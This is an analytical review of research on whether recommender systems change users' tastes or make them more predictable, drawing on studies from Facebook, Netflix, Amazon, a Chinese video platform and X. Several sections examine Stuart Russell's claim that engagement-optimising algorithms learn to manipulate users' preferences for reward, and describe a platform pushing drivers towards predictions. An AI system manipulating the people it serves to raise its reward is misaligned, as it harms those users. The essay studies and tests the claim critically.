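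Surveys can correct some of the mistakes that come from treating clicks as preferences, since someone who watches a video to the end may still say it wasn't worth her time. But surveys don't remove the incentive to change people. If a recommender gradually gives someone an interest in celebrity gossip, she may truthfully report that its gossip videos match her interests very well. A company that selects for high ratings could then favour a version of the recommender that changes people's interests over one that learns the interests they already have.

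### Detecting feedback with random noise

A company can find out whether its predictions affect later ones by making small random changes to some of them. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues proposed this method in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* for large systems in which many models feed into one another and nobody knows every way a prediction might come back as data. In their example, a search engine has learned that news results get more clicks, so it features results that it predicts are news. Featuring a result brings it more clicks, which can then make the model assign a higher probability that it is news.

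Today's and tomorrow's predictions are almost always similar, so a correlation between them doesn't show that one caused the other. Wager and colleagues get around this as follows:

1. Compute today's predictions in the usual way.
2. Add a small random number to each one before using it.
3. Compute tomorrow's predictions.
4. Check whether they tend to be higher where the random number was higher.

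The random numbers don't depend on anything else in the system, so if tomorrow's predictions vary with them, today's predictions must have had an effect. In the simplest case, tomorrow's prediction is a linear function of today's, with slope *β*. If *β* is 0.5, adding one percentage point to a prediction today raises tomorrow's prediction by half a point.

The noise can be small if there are enough predictions. With *n* independent predictions, the typical error in the estimate of *β* is about

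(standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions) / (standard deviation of the noise × √*n*).

If tomorrow's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, then 100,000 predictions give an estimate of the slope with a standard error of about 0.03, so a slope of 0.5 would be easy to detect. Engineers can reduce the error further by accounting for what they can already infer about tomorrow's prediction from today's, and a more general version of the method can detect nonlinear effects.

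Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 historical records from a search engine. They simulated five time periods and added artificial feedback to the records, using about half a dozen rules that didn't quite fit the method's assumptions. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. Because the feedback was artificial, the test shows that the method can work, but not that the search engine's predictions were affecting its users.

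A positive result on a live platform wouldn't show that people's tastes had changed, because videos placed higher on the page get more clicks anyway. To separate the two effects, engineers could wait several weeks and then show the same people similar videos in random positions. If those who had received the higher predictions still clicked more often, the recommender would probably have changed what they respond to. Repeating this for two competing versions would show whether one changes people more than the other, which an ordinary A/B test doesn't measure.

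## Retraining loops in a Facebook model, a simulated shop and live platforms

Even a company that never compared versions of its recommender would retrain it on people's responses to what it showed them. This loop can run for years without changing anyone's tastes, because people's behaviour depends on what they are shown as well as on what they like. Their tastes drift only if seeing an item changes how much they want similar ones. Most studies of the loop observe one or two of these steps and assume the rest.

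### Preference amplification

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues assumed that tastes drift and worked out what effect retraining would then have. They use "preference amplification" to mean that a user's interests narrow towards whatever the recommender shows her. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook.

Their recommender uses matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes every user and every item with a short list of numbers. For a film, one number might stand for how violent it is, and the matching number in a user's list for how much she likes violence. Multiplying the two lists pair by pair and adding up the results gives a score *s*, and the predicted chance of a like is

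1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

A score of 0 means a 50% chance, a score of 2 means 88% and a score of −2 means 12%. Each round of training adjusts the user's numbers but keeps the items' numbers fixed.

The drift assumption is that a user's true chance of liking an item is always a little more extreme than the prediction:

true chance = predicted chance + *γ* × *d* × 2.33 × *s* × e^(−*s*²).

Here *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how easily she is influenced, and *d* is how far the predicted chance can still move, which is its distance to 1 if the score is positive or to 0 if it is negative. The last part of the formula makes drift strongest at moderate scores and tiny at extreme ones, on the assumption that people with firm opinions hardly change their minds.

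Suppose *γ* is 0.5 and an item has a score of 0.5. The recommender predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. Training raises the score to close the gap, but the higher score also raises the true chance, so the gap opens again. The only performatively stable model, which retraining would leave unchanged, gives every item a score of 0. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that if the items are varied enough, a user who starts anywhere else moves further from that point in every round. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, scores rise each round for every item she initially leaned towards and fall for every item she leaned against, so her chances of liking them move towards 1 or 0.

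The proof shows which way the predictions move but not how fast. In the simplest case, with one item whose single feature equals 1 and a training step of size 1, the prediction for this user reaches 90% after about 115 rounds and 95% after about 5,600. It would need billions of rounds to reach 99%. With many items the scores can go further, because her likes for middling items keep raising the numbers that also determine her favourites' scores. Kalimeris and colleagues saw chances move towards the extremes within 200 rounds on 100,000 invented items. They saw the same over 750 rounds when they took the starting numbers from real ratings of films and songs, but only those numbers came from real data, and they still assumed the drift.

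A user whose chance of liking an item rises from 79% to 90% becomes easier to predict under the loss formula, and here that happens without any selection for accuracy. But retraining itself doesn't favour this outcome, which depends entirely on which way people are assumed to drift. If we reverse the drift, so that a user tires of whatever suits her, small training steps shrink every score towards 0. She ends up liking each item half the time, which makes her as unpredictable as possible.

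The assumption is also stronger than it looks. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, describes the drift as a "slight inclination". The proof holds for any *γ* above zero, but most of the simulations use 0.5, which puts the true chance in the example 17 percentage points above the prediction. The formula also does not account for what the user has seen, so her liking for an item depends on its current score even if the recommender has never shown it to her.

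How quickly the feed narrows depends on how randomly the recommender chooses items. In the model, it draws each item with a probability proportional to e^(*βs*), where *s* is the item's score. Given one item with a score of 1 and another with a score of 0, it picks the first 62% of the time if *β* is 0.5 and 88% of the time if *β* is 2. In the simulations, a higher *β*, which makes the choice less random, concentrated the feed faster on items that had matched the user from the beginning. More randomness didn't always slow the change in the user, though. Her numbers grew faster with a high *β* on the film and song data but more slowly on the invented items.

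Kalimeris and colleagues also simulated two remedies for users who lean towards problematic content. Removing most of that content failed. Even when it made up only one item in a thousand, the chance that the recommender would show it kept rising, because ordinary items that resembled it led the recommender to it. Adjusting a user's numbers more slowly worked better. In this model, though, the user's tastes follow her scores, so slowing changes in the scores also slows changes in her tastes. A real person's tastes might keep changing while the recommender lagged behind.

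The team then tried a cruder remedy on Facebook's video recommender. They found users for whom more than a quarter of the videos shown over a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook allows. For 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. They left the scores unchanged for a control group of another 37,000. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

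This shows that changing what people are shown changes their behaviour. Nobody measured their tastes, and the result fits the model rather badly. In the model, people shown a kind of video come to like it more, so removing it should reduce likes. A simpler explanation seems to be that the recommender had been showing these people more nudity than they wanted.

### Varied baskets, fewer bestsellers

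People's behaviour can also converge while their tastes stay the same. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) describes an early simulation of 100 users with fixed preferences, which compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step. Repeated retraining made users' choices more alike without giving them more of what they valued, and the users who were served worst tended to be those whose behaviour converged most. Someone who saw only the logs might have concluded that the users' tastes had converged too.

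Newer simulations start from real purchases. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used Amazon purchase histories that American customers had volunteered. They kept 2,191 regular buyers, whose purchases fell into 1,561 categories such as vitamins. After six months of real data, a simulated shop takes over for two years:

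1. Each day, the same customers arrive as in the real record and buy the same number of items.
2. For each purchase there is a fixed probability, the adoption rate, that the customer picks from a list of 20 recommendations.
3. Otherwise she chooses for herself from a set that is 40% bestsellers, 40% things she has bought before and 20% things new to her.
4. At the end of each month, the program retrains the recommender on recent purchases, including the simulated ones.

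Barlacchi and colleagues ran the shop with seven recommenders and adoption rates from 0 to 100%. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 as they concentrate on a few. With most of the recommenders, higher adoption made each customer's purchases more even but the shop's total sales less even.

Even in a shop with three customers, each person's purchases can become more even while the shop's total sales become more concentrated. Ann buys tea nine times and vitamins once. Ben does the same with paint and vitamins, and Cal with dog food and vitamins. A recommender then leads each of them to buy vitamins five times and their old favourite five times. Each customer's purchases are now evenly split, so their Gini coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0. But vitamins have gone from 3 of the shop's 30 sales to 15, and the shop's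 coefficient rises from 0.15 to 0.25.

Ann has become harder to predict, at least from her totals alone. The best guess at her next purchase used to be right nine times in ten and is now right half the time. A predictor that also used what was on her screen might do better.

The size of these effects depended heavily on the recommender. NeuMF and LightGCN, two neural-network methods, differed most:

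| | NeuMF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with at least one correct prediction in the top ten | 67% | 60% |
| Fall in customers' average Gini, from no adoption to full adoption | 35% | 11% |
| Loss of variety in the shop's total sales | almost none | 28% |
| Change in how much customers' purchases overlap | −33% | +110% |

NeuMF was the most accurate of the seven recommenders and also kept customers the most distinct, so an accurate recommender doesn't have to make people alike. Under full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, so its customers could hardly avoid converging.

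The Gini coefficient is an awkward measure of one person's variety. Barlacchi and colleagues compute it only over the items a customer has bought, so someone who buys nothing but tea scores 0. If Ann, who buys equal amounts of tea and vitamins, buys paint once, her coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.24, as if her purchases had become less varied.

In a follow-up study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music site Last.fm. Comparing adoption rates at the end of two years, they again found that shop-wide sales were more concentrated where people followed recommendations more. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all Amazon sales was 0.71 at no adoption and 0.95 at full adoption. Raising adoption from 20% to 80% in one comparison increased coffee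 sales by 36% and cut sales of electrical outlets by 86%. The effects were smaller in the music data, where the overlap between listeners rose by at most about 15%. On Amazon, three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between shoppers.

They then followed each population month by month and found that individual variety fell steadily at every adoption rate. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety is an illusion and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

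But the simulation included an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows recommendations, so the recommender can't have caused the narrowing in that case. The narrowing may come from the rule for customers' own choices, which favours what they have bought before. It may also come from the measure, since repeat purchases of favourites accumulate as the history grows, alongside items bought only once. The curves for higher adoption rates rose in much the same way, so the simulation gives little reason to think that recommenders cause the narrowing over time. It gives better evidence that they can concentrate total sales, since that result differs clearly between zero and full adoption.

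In both studies, the data fixed who shopped on which day and how much they bought. The researchers chose how often people accept recommendations and how past purchases influence later ones. They left out prices and brand loyalty. The 2025 paper notes that retraining more or less often than once a month might change the results.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform raised these clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, stopping for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000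 from the other 90%.

The reminders backfired. During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. After the campaign, overall use stayed about 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the gap faded, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder clip, compared with 2% of the control group. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among the people who got a clip because of the boost. That is a very large effect for one short video, and it would be useful to repeat the experiment on another platform.

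Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The campaign forced it to show them one, which unintentionally served as exploration. People watched, the next round of training picked up their response, and the feed moved towards things they enjoyed.

The obvious alternative is that the clips changed the viewers directly, perhaps by working as advertisements for celebrities. Luo and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to separate the two:

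- **What the recommender showed.** In the eight weeks after the campaign, treated users' feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sport and a smaller share of news, cars and books. A category gained more if, before the campaign, it had appeared often in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos.
- **What people did with it.** Treated users also watched a larger share of the videos they were shown, but this happened in almost every category and didn't follow the same pattern. An advertisement for celebrities should have had most effect on videos related to celebrities.
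- **Live streams.** Viewing of live broadcasts, which lie outside the short-video feed, didn't change. That counts against the idea that the clips made people fonder of the platform in general.

This is decent evidence that the feed changed, but weaker evidence for why. The process is supposed to have started with celebrity videos, but their share rose only slightly after the campaign. The relative increase was 0.58% from a base of 2.03%, or one extra celebrity video in about 8,500 videos. The share of games rose about thirteen times as much in absolute terms. Luo and colleagues also report that the celebrity share rose most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, as their theory predicts, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

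These tests don't rule out time of day as another explanation. The platform's recommender takes the hour into account, and the treated users were now up later. If it shows more games and anime at 3 a.m. and more news at noon, their feeds would have shifted even if it had learned nothing about them. The cause would then be a habit of staying up late, which the clips might have started in some other way. Comparing what the two groups saw at the same hour would help settle this.

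Luo and colleagues observed a random change in the display, a change in behaviour and a lasting change in the feed. They had no access to the model, so they inferred that retraining linked the change in behaviour to the change in the feed. The platform also didn't tell them the size of the boost. If they are right about the retraining, the recommender learned from both groups' data, so the control group's feeds may also have shifted, making the measured effect too small.

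Even on their account, people's tastes need not have changed. The recommender found a liking people already had, which in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms is learning rather than steering. A feed can become more engaging for weeks this way, and an outside observer would find it hard to distinguish from a feed that had changed what its users want.

### Showing and wanting at Netflix

A film at the top of Netflix's home page gets more viewers. People may have come to want it, or they may simply have noticed it. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, most of them Netflix employees, built a model that treats taste and display separately. In their model, the value of a title to a user on a given day is

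taste + display bonus + chance.

A neural network estimates a viewer's taste from everything she has watched. The bonus applies only while a title is on her page, and its size depends on the title and its position. The researchers fitted the model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users, who could choose from some 7,000 titles. Netflix shows people what they already like, but its recommender also varies some of what it shows in order to learn. This variation lets the model separate the effect of displaying a title from the viewer's existing taste for it.

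To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week experiment on eight groups of about a million users each. In each group it showed one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows, more often in place of some others. When Netflix showed a title less and it lost viewers, some of them switched to particular other titles and some watched nothing. The model's predictions of these switches had a correlation of 0.86 with the switches the researchers measured, so it seems to capture the immediate effect of showing a title more or less often quite well.

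According to the model, showing a title to an average user roughly triples her chance of watching it. But Netflix doesn't show titles to average users. The researchers compared people who get a recommendation for a title with average people who don't, and split the difference in viewing into three parts:

| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| People who get the recommendation were likelier to watch the title anyway | 51.3% |
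| Display raises anyone's chance of watching | 6.8% |
| People who get the recommendation respond to it more than average | 41.9% |

The model gives every user the same bonus for a given title in a given position, so the last figure doesn't mean that Netflix has found suggestible people. The same bonus raises the chance of a choice more for someone who was already close to choosing the title. A bonus that triples the odds raises a viewer's chance from 0.1% to about 0.3%, or from 10% to 25%.

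Better matching can therefore raise viewing a good deal without changing users' tastes. The researchers used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with basic matrix factorisation, the kind of method it used ten years earlier. Engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall by 4%. It would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone and by 16% if it recommended titles at random.

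The model does allow recommendations to change what people want. If someone watches a title because it was on her page, it joins her history and alters the model's estimate of her taste from then on. But the experiment only tested how people chose while their home pages were altered, not whether a million people who had seen more unscripted shows for five weeks still preferred them once their pages went back to normal.

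The 51.3% measures what people would have watched unprompted in early 2025, after years of recommendations, so it reflects tastes that Netflix helped form. Someone who now looks for Korean dramas may have started because Netflix once suggested one on her home page, and the model would count that interest as her own taste.

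## Whether users have become more predictable

Recommendations could help to form people's tastes without making those tastes easier to predict. Stuart Russell argues that they do make them easier to predict. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that the way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people what they already like. The platform can then show these users items they are likely to click on, and earn more from them. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of these algorithms.

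Russell returned to the subject in his BBC Reith Lectures. According to Computing's *Social media*, a trade-press article, he said that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its reward, although such algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds". In the article's summary, the algorithm maximises time spent on the platform instead of clicks, but still makes people more predictable.

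The argument combines five claims:

1. What a feed shows people changes what they want.
2. The change makes it easier to predict which items they will click on.
3. People with extreme political views are easier to predict than others.
4. People who are easier to predict click more.
5. The algorithm changes people because doing so raises its reward.

A company could check the third claim from its logs by comparing how well the same model predicts users with different political views. The model would need equally long histories for everyone, because people with strong views may use the service more and leave more data. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the feed had made anyone extreme, or that moderate users would be easier to predict if they became extreme.

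The fourth claim depends on what "predictable" means, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Russell's argument requires that the platform can predict *which* items a user will click on, as it could with Ben, who clicked only on cooking posts.

The fifth claim is about a system that learns from the later effects of what it shows. A model trained on logs to predict clicks doesn't learn this way, but selection among models can still favour one that changes people, even if no model has learned to change them.

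### Is the influence strong enough?

In the online forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff quoted Russell's passage and asked whether anyone knew of evidence for it. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubted that existing ones did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain in accuracy would be indistinguishable from noise. It would also be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

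Ozzie Gooen replied that there are many anecdotes about news channels changing their viewers, and that a recommender could have the same effect by leading people to such channels. Freitas-Groff answered that people probably change only after prolonged exposure to a news channel. A recommender would have to suggest the channel's videos repeatedly, and the clicks on those videos would affect its reward far more than any later change in the viewer.

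This answer depends on whether a small change in the viewer lasts long enough to make up for the clicks lost in causing it. Suppose that a viewer has a 5% chance of clicking on one video and a 4% chance of clicking on another, but seeing the second raises her chance of clicking on every later video by 0.001 percentage points. Showing the second video loses an expected 0.01 clicks now and gains them back over the next 1,000 videos. On Narayanan's assumptions, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok sees about 360 videos a day, so this would take less than three days if the effect lasted.

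A myopic recommender would still choose the first video. A planner might choose the second, but only if its training could detect such a small effect. Engineers comparing two groups would need about 3.8 billion later videos per group, or a day's viewing by some eleven million of these people, to distinguish the effect from chance by two standard errors. A large platform could run this comparison for a change to its whole ranking system, but not for each of its millions of videos. Noise is therefore a strong objection to the claim that recommenders pick out individual items that change people, but a weaker objection to the claim that some designs change people more than others.

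### Information and by-products

Freitas-Groff also distinguished new preferences from new information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may click on its later videos just because she now knows it exists. Her clicks become easier to predict, and the recommender has an incentive to introduce her to the channel, but her preferences may not have changed. He took Russell to mean that people's preferences change even when their information stays the same.

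Gooen thought the line between the two was thin, and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on. The recommender becomes more accurate either way, so the distinction matters mainly for judging what has happened to the user. It can be tested in simple cases. If people who have never heard of the channel behave like its viewers as soon as they find out about it, the difference was one of information.

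A participant called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation for extreme feeds. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows them more of it, and this may make them more extreme. In that case the change in users is a by-product and isn't caused by their predictability. To separate the two explanations, reallyeli suggested imagining that extreme content did not make people's views more predictable. Training would probably still produce the same recommender, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

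Two replies defended Russell's explanation. Sam Clarke argued that it doesn't matter whether a model changes people "intentionally" if changing them is a good way to reduce its loss. This is a fair reply when the loss comes from live users, but changing people can't reduce a loss that engineers calculate from old logs. Another participant, nora, argued that there would be strong pressure to change people if their preferences were malleable and recommenders were strong enough to detect this. But this pressure would exist only if the recommender's score also included the benefits of the change.

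A change in users can be just as harmful whether it is the algorithm's aim or a by-product, but the two cases call for different remedies. reallyeli proposed an experiment to tell them apart. The algorithm can recommend either an item that many people will click on, or one that gets fewer clicks but makes those who click more polarised. If it came to recommend the second item over the first, immediate clicks couldn't be the reason. The same design would work with an item that makes people more predictable, though someone would first have to find one.

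Some platforms have tried systems that could learn such a preference. One paper describes Facebook's use of deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications. The method suggests some short-term planning, but the paper doesn't make clear whether a myopic method would have worked just as well.

### How much a plausible theory is worth

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah more broadly challenged the popular worries about addiction, filter bubbles and polarisation. He found several widely read arguments unconvincing, partly because many of the supposed problems seemed older than recommenders. In one example, a podcast interviewer suggested to Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of technology companies, that WhatsApp could act as a control group because it had no recommender or advertisements, and that bad things happened there too. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, and seemed to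 think this supported his case.

Shah thinks a plausible theory about a technology used by billions of people is only slightly better than a random guess, so even medium-quality data should override it. When another commenter pointed to companies' obvious incentive to train systems that keep people on their platforms, Shah replied that this was a good reason to consider the hypothesis but not to believe it. The data he had seen did not favour it, though he doesn't claim that recommenders are harmless. He also distinguished the side effects of optimising for engagement from tools that people design to persuade, which he was confident someone could eventually build.

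One of the works Shah criticised was *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), in which Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon listed political radicalisation among the side effects of recommenders. In October 2021 they added a note accepting his criticism and calling the evidence for such harms "quite weak and speculative". In a later interview with the forecasting group Sentinel, Vendrov said of the 2019 worries about addiction and polarisation that "we still don't know if that's true".

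These criticisms were mostly about polarisation, but they apply more strongly to predictability, because researchers have at least run large experiments on polarisation. Neither Russell's critics nor his defenders in these discussions offered any measurement of how predictable people are.

### Prediction error when a platform changes behaviour

In *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, Shmueli and Tafti (2020) worked out how much accuracy a platform could gain by changing people's behavior. They say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this.

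If nobody influences the outcome, a model's average squared error is

noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the variation in behaviour that remains even if the model captures the true relationship between its inputs and the outcome. Bias is the true average outcome minus the model's average prediction. Variance measures how much the predictions would change if engineers trained the model on a different sample. If the platform then changes people's behaviour, the error becomes

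new noise + (treatment effect + bias)² + variance,

where the treatment effect is the average change in behaviour.

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a day people will spend on an app, with a noise of 4, a bias of −1 and a variance of 0.5. The negative bias means that its predictions are on average one minute too high. Its error is 4 + (−1)² + 0.5 = 5.5. The platform now sends notifications that raise use by one minute a day and make it more regular, which reduces the noise to 3. The error falls to

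3 + (1 − 1)² + 0.5 = 3.5.

Half of the gain in accuracy comes from shifting users' behaviour towards what the model had wrongly predicted, and the other half comes from making their behaviour less variable, so none of it comes from improvements to the model.

Too much influence increases the error. If the notifications raised use by three minutes instead of one, the error would be 3 + (3 − 1)² + 0.5 = 7.5. If the noise is unchanged, influence reduces the error only when it acts against the bias and is less than twice as large. Here, the notifications would have to add more than zero but less than two minutes.

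A platform with an accurate model has less to gain from this kind of correction. If the bias is zero, any change in average behaviour adds to the error, so influence helps only if it reduces the noise by more than that amount. Shmueli and Tafti expect bias to be very small for deep-learning models trained on massive data. Such a platform could therefore benefit only from the change that Russell describes, in which people become more predictable.

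The formula applies to quantities like minutes of use. With clicks, the platform can't change the average and the noise separately, because the noise is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the click rate.

In the paper's main scenario, a ride-sharing company wants to sell an insurer predictions of how risky its drivers are, measured by how much they use the app while driving. The company predicts each driver's use a week ahead, then uses a reinforcement-learning system to adjust notifications and push the driver towards the prediction. The forecasts look very accurate to the insurer, but this is partly because the company has made drivers with high predicted risk more dangerous.

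This is deliberate modification towards a fixed prediction, although Shmueli and Tafti note that a team could also mistakenly set an objective that rewards it. Selection can happen without a fixed target or such an objective.

Prediction error on a live platform can fall because the model has improved, so a fall isn't evidence for Russell's claim. If the error is low only because the platform keeps pushing people towards its predictions, it may rise again when the platform stops doing so.

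### Whether Amazon's readers found it harder to change

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies which profit from predicting behaviour end up shaping it, because that is the surest way to predict it. Rystrøm (2023) reasoned that if Zuboff is right, Amazon's recommender should have made it harder over time for readers to change their tastes. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* tested this prediction on Amazon data.

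He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury had proposed in 2019. For one reader and one category of book, it works as follows:

1. In each period, multiply each of the reader's ratings by how relevant the book is to the category, from 0 to 1, and add up the results.
2. Set an upper and a lower threshold at two standard deviations above and below her recent average.
3. Count a change of taste when her score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one.
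4. Add up her scores for the periods in between. This total is the barrier.

For example, suppose a reader gives five stars to a thriller and three stars to a crime novel whose relevance to thrillers is 0.5. Her thriller score is 5 + (0.5 × 3) = 6.5. If that is above her upper threshold, and her next scores are 4, 3 and 4 before her score drops below her lower threshold, her barrier is 4 + 3 + 4 = 11.

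Rystrøm started with about 51 million ratings that some 15 million people gave to books on Amazon between 1998 and 2018. About 350,000 of them had rated more than 20 books, and just over 50,000 of those had changed their tastes by this definition. After he adjusted for how many books people rated and for differences between readers and between categories, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years.

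Rystrøm says this is no "smoking gun". Ratings are only a small part of what people do on Amazon, and its recommender probably learns more from what they buy and browse. The sample is mostly very active reviewers, with few observations from the early years.

The measure also covers only readers whose tastes changed. It would miss any reader whose tastes Amazon had kept from changing, and those readers matter most to the theory.

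The study has no comparison group either, so it can't show that the recommender caused the trend. Rystrøm cites a 2014 study of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, that shows why this gap is serious. The variety of content that users saw fell slightly over time, but it fell less for users who followed the site's recommendations than for those who didn't, so it would have been a mistake to blame the recommender for the overall trend.

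Even a well-measured rise in the barrier wouldn't show that readers had become more predictable. A reader whose ratings have always varied a lot has widely spaced thresholds, and a given drop in her interest is less likely to cross one, so her barrier could be high because her behaviour is erratic. The study gives some reason to investigate whether tastes have become harder to change, but almost no evidence about whether they have become easier to predict.

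### How to measure a change in predictability

None of the studies described here measured whether the same people became more predictable over time, or more predictable under one feed than under another. Platforms have the data to measure this and may have done so privately.

Freitas-Groff sketched the basic experiment in 2021. He would expose one group to a recommender and not another, then put both in the same environment and see whether the first group was more predictable. He suspected that the experiment would find no difference, and he acknowledged that it wouldn't separate preferences from information. A fuller version might work like this:

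1. Randomly assign existing users to a personalised feed or to one that doesn't respond to their behaviour, and keep them there for several months.
2. Before and after this period, show everyone test posts drawn at random from the same pool, in random positions.
3. Use the same reference predictor to predict both groups' responses.
4. Compare how much each group's predictability has changed.
5. Return everyone to the same feed and repeat the test a few weeks later, to see whether any difference lasts.

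The test posts prevent a feed from making its users look predictable just by showing them easier items. The reference predictor prevents improvements in the platform's own model from looking like changes in people. But researchers have to choose carefully which parts of the predictor to hold fixed. If they train it once and then freeze it, its predictions may become outdated as people change. The table shows the average loss for a user whose response to cooking posts changes, if each model predicted her original click rate exactly:

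| Change in her click rate | Loss of a frozen model, before and after | Loss of a refitted model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.09 |
| 90% to 10% | 0.09, 0.73 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| 90% to 50% | 0.09, 0.41 | 0.09, 0.25 |

The frozen model completely misses the first user's increase in predictability, and it makes the second user look far less predictable although her predictability has not changed. Researchers should therefore fix the predictor's design, its inputs and the amount of training data, but refit it for each group at each date, training it on some of the test responses and measuring its loss on the rest. A frozen copy would still be useful as a separate check on whether behaviour had changed at all.

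Loss can also fall because people click less often. If their click rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the loss of a model that knows only this average roughly halves. Researchers can correct for this by reporting how much lower the reference predictor's loss is, in percentage terms, than that of a model that always guesses the person's average click rate. In the earlier example, the reduction is zero for Anna, whose clicks didn't depend on the topic, and about 9% for Ben. Russell's second claim implies that a personalised feed should increase this percentage.

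The researchers would need to follow everyone they assigned, including people who stop using the service, because a change in who uses it can look like a change in the users themselves. A study of Reddit, described by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, found that political polarisation rose there before the 2016 US election because of an influx of new, largely right-wing users, not because existing users became more radical.

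A third group could help distinguish the effect of new information from a change in tastes. Its members would use the unpersonalised feed and, just before the final test, get a short introduction to the channels and topics that people had discovered through the personalised one. If this made them as predictable as the personalised group, new information would be enough to explain the difference. If it didn't, a change in tastes would be more likely, though habit might also contribute.

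Such an experiment would need a lot of data. At a click rate of 1%, a person who saw 100 test posts would click on only one, on average. Asking people to choose between pairs of posts would give more information per question, but their answers might differ from what they do when they scroll. Finding no difference between the groups would also be hard to interpret, because both would already have been exposed to years of recommendations, and a few months on another feed might not undo the effects.

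A positive result would support Russell's first two claims but not the fifth, because people could become more predictable as a by-product. To test the fifth, researchers could repeat the experiment with many pairs of competing versions that initially get the same number of clicks. If the company's usual process for choosing between them favoured the versions that made people more predictable, immediate clicks couldn't explain the pattern.

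## Experiments on X: political attitudes, follows and replies

Two randomised experiments on X showed that changing people's feeds can change their political views or feelings within weeks. This lends some support to the first claim in Russell's argument, that what a feed shows people changes what they want. But political views aren't quite the same as wants, and neither experiment tested whether people became easier to predict.

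### Switching the algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a "For You" feed, which an algorithm selects and orders, and a "Following" feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. They then asked the users about their political views. In all, 4,965 people finished the study, and about 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

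About three quarters of the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. In each, the comparison group kept the feed it already had. The table shows the differences in percentage points:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
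|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelenskyy | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. The estimates in the first column are still imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 1.8 to 13.0 points for Zelenskyy. A combined index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (P = 0.004). This is firmer evidence because the index doesn't depend on selecting the questions whose answers changed.

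Switching the algorithm off had no effect, and a small sample can't explain this, since three times as many people took part in that experiment. The combined index moved by 0.017 standard deviations. The reported P value implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal as large as the original shift.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on party identification or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party). Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

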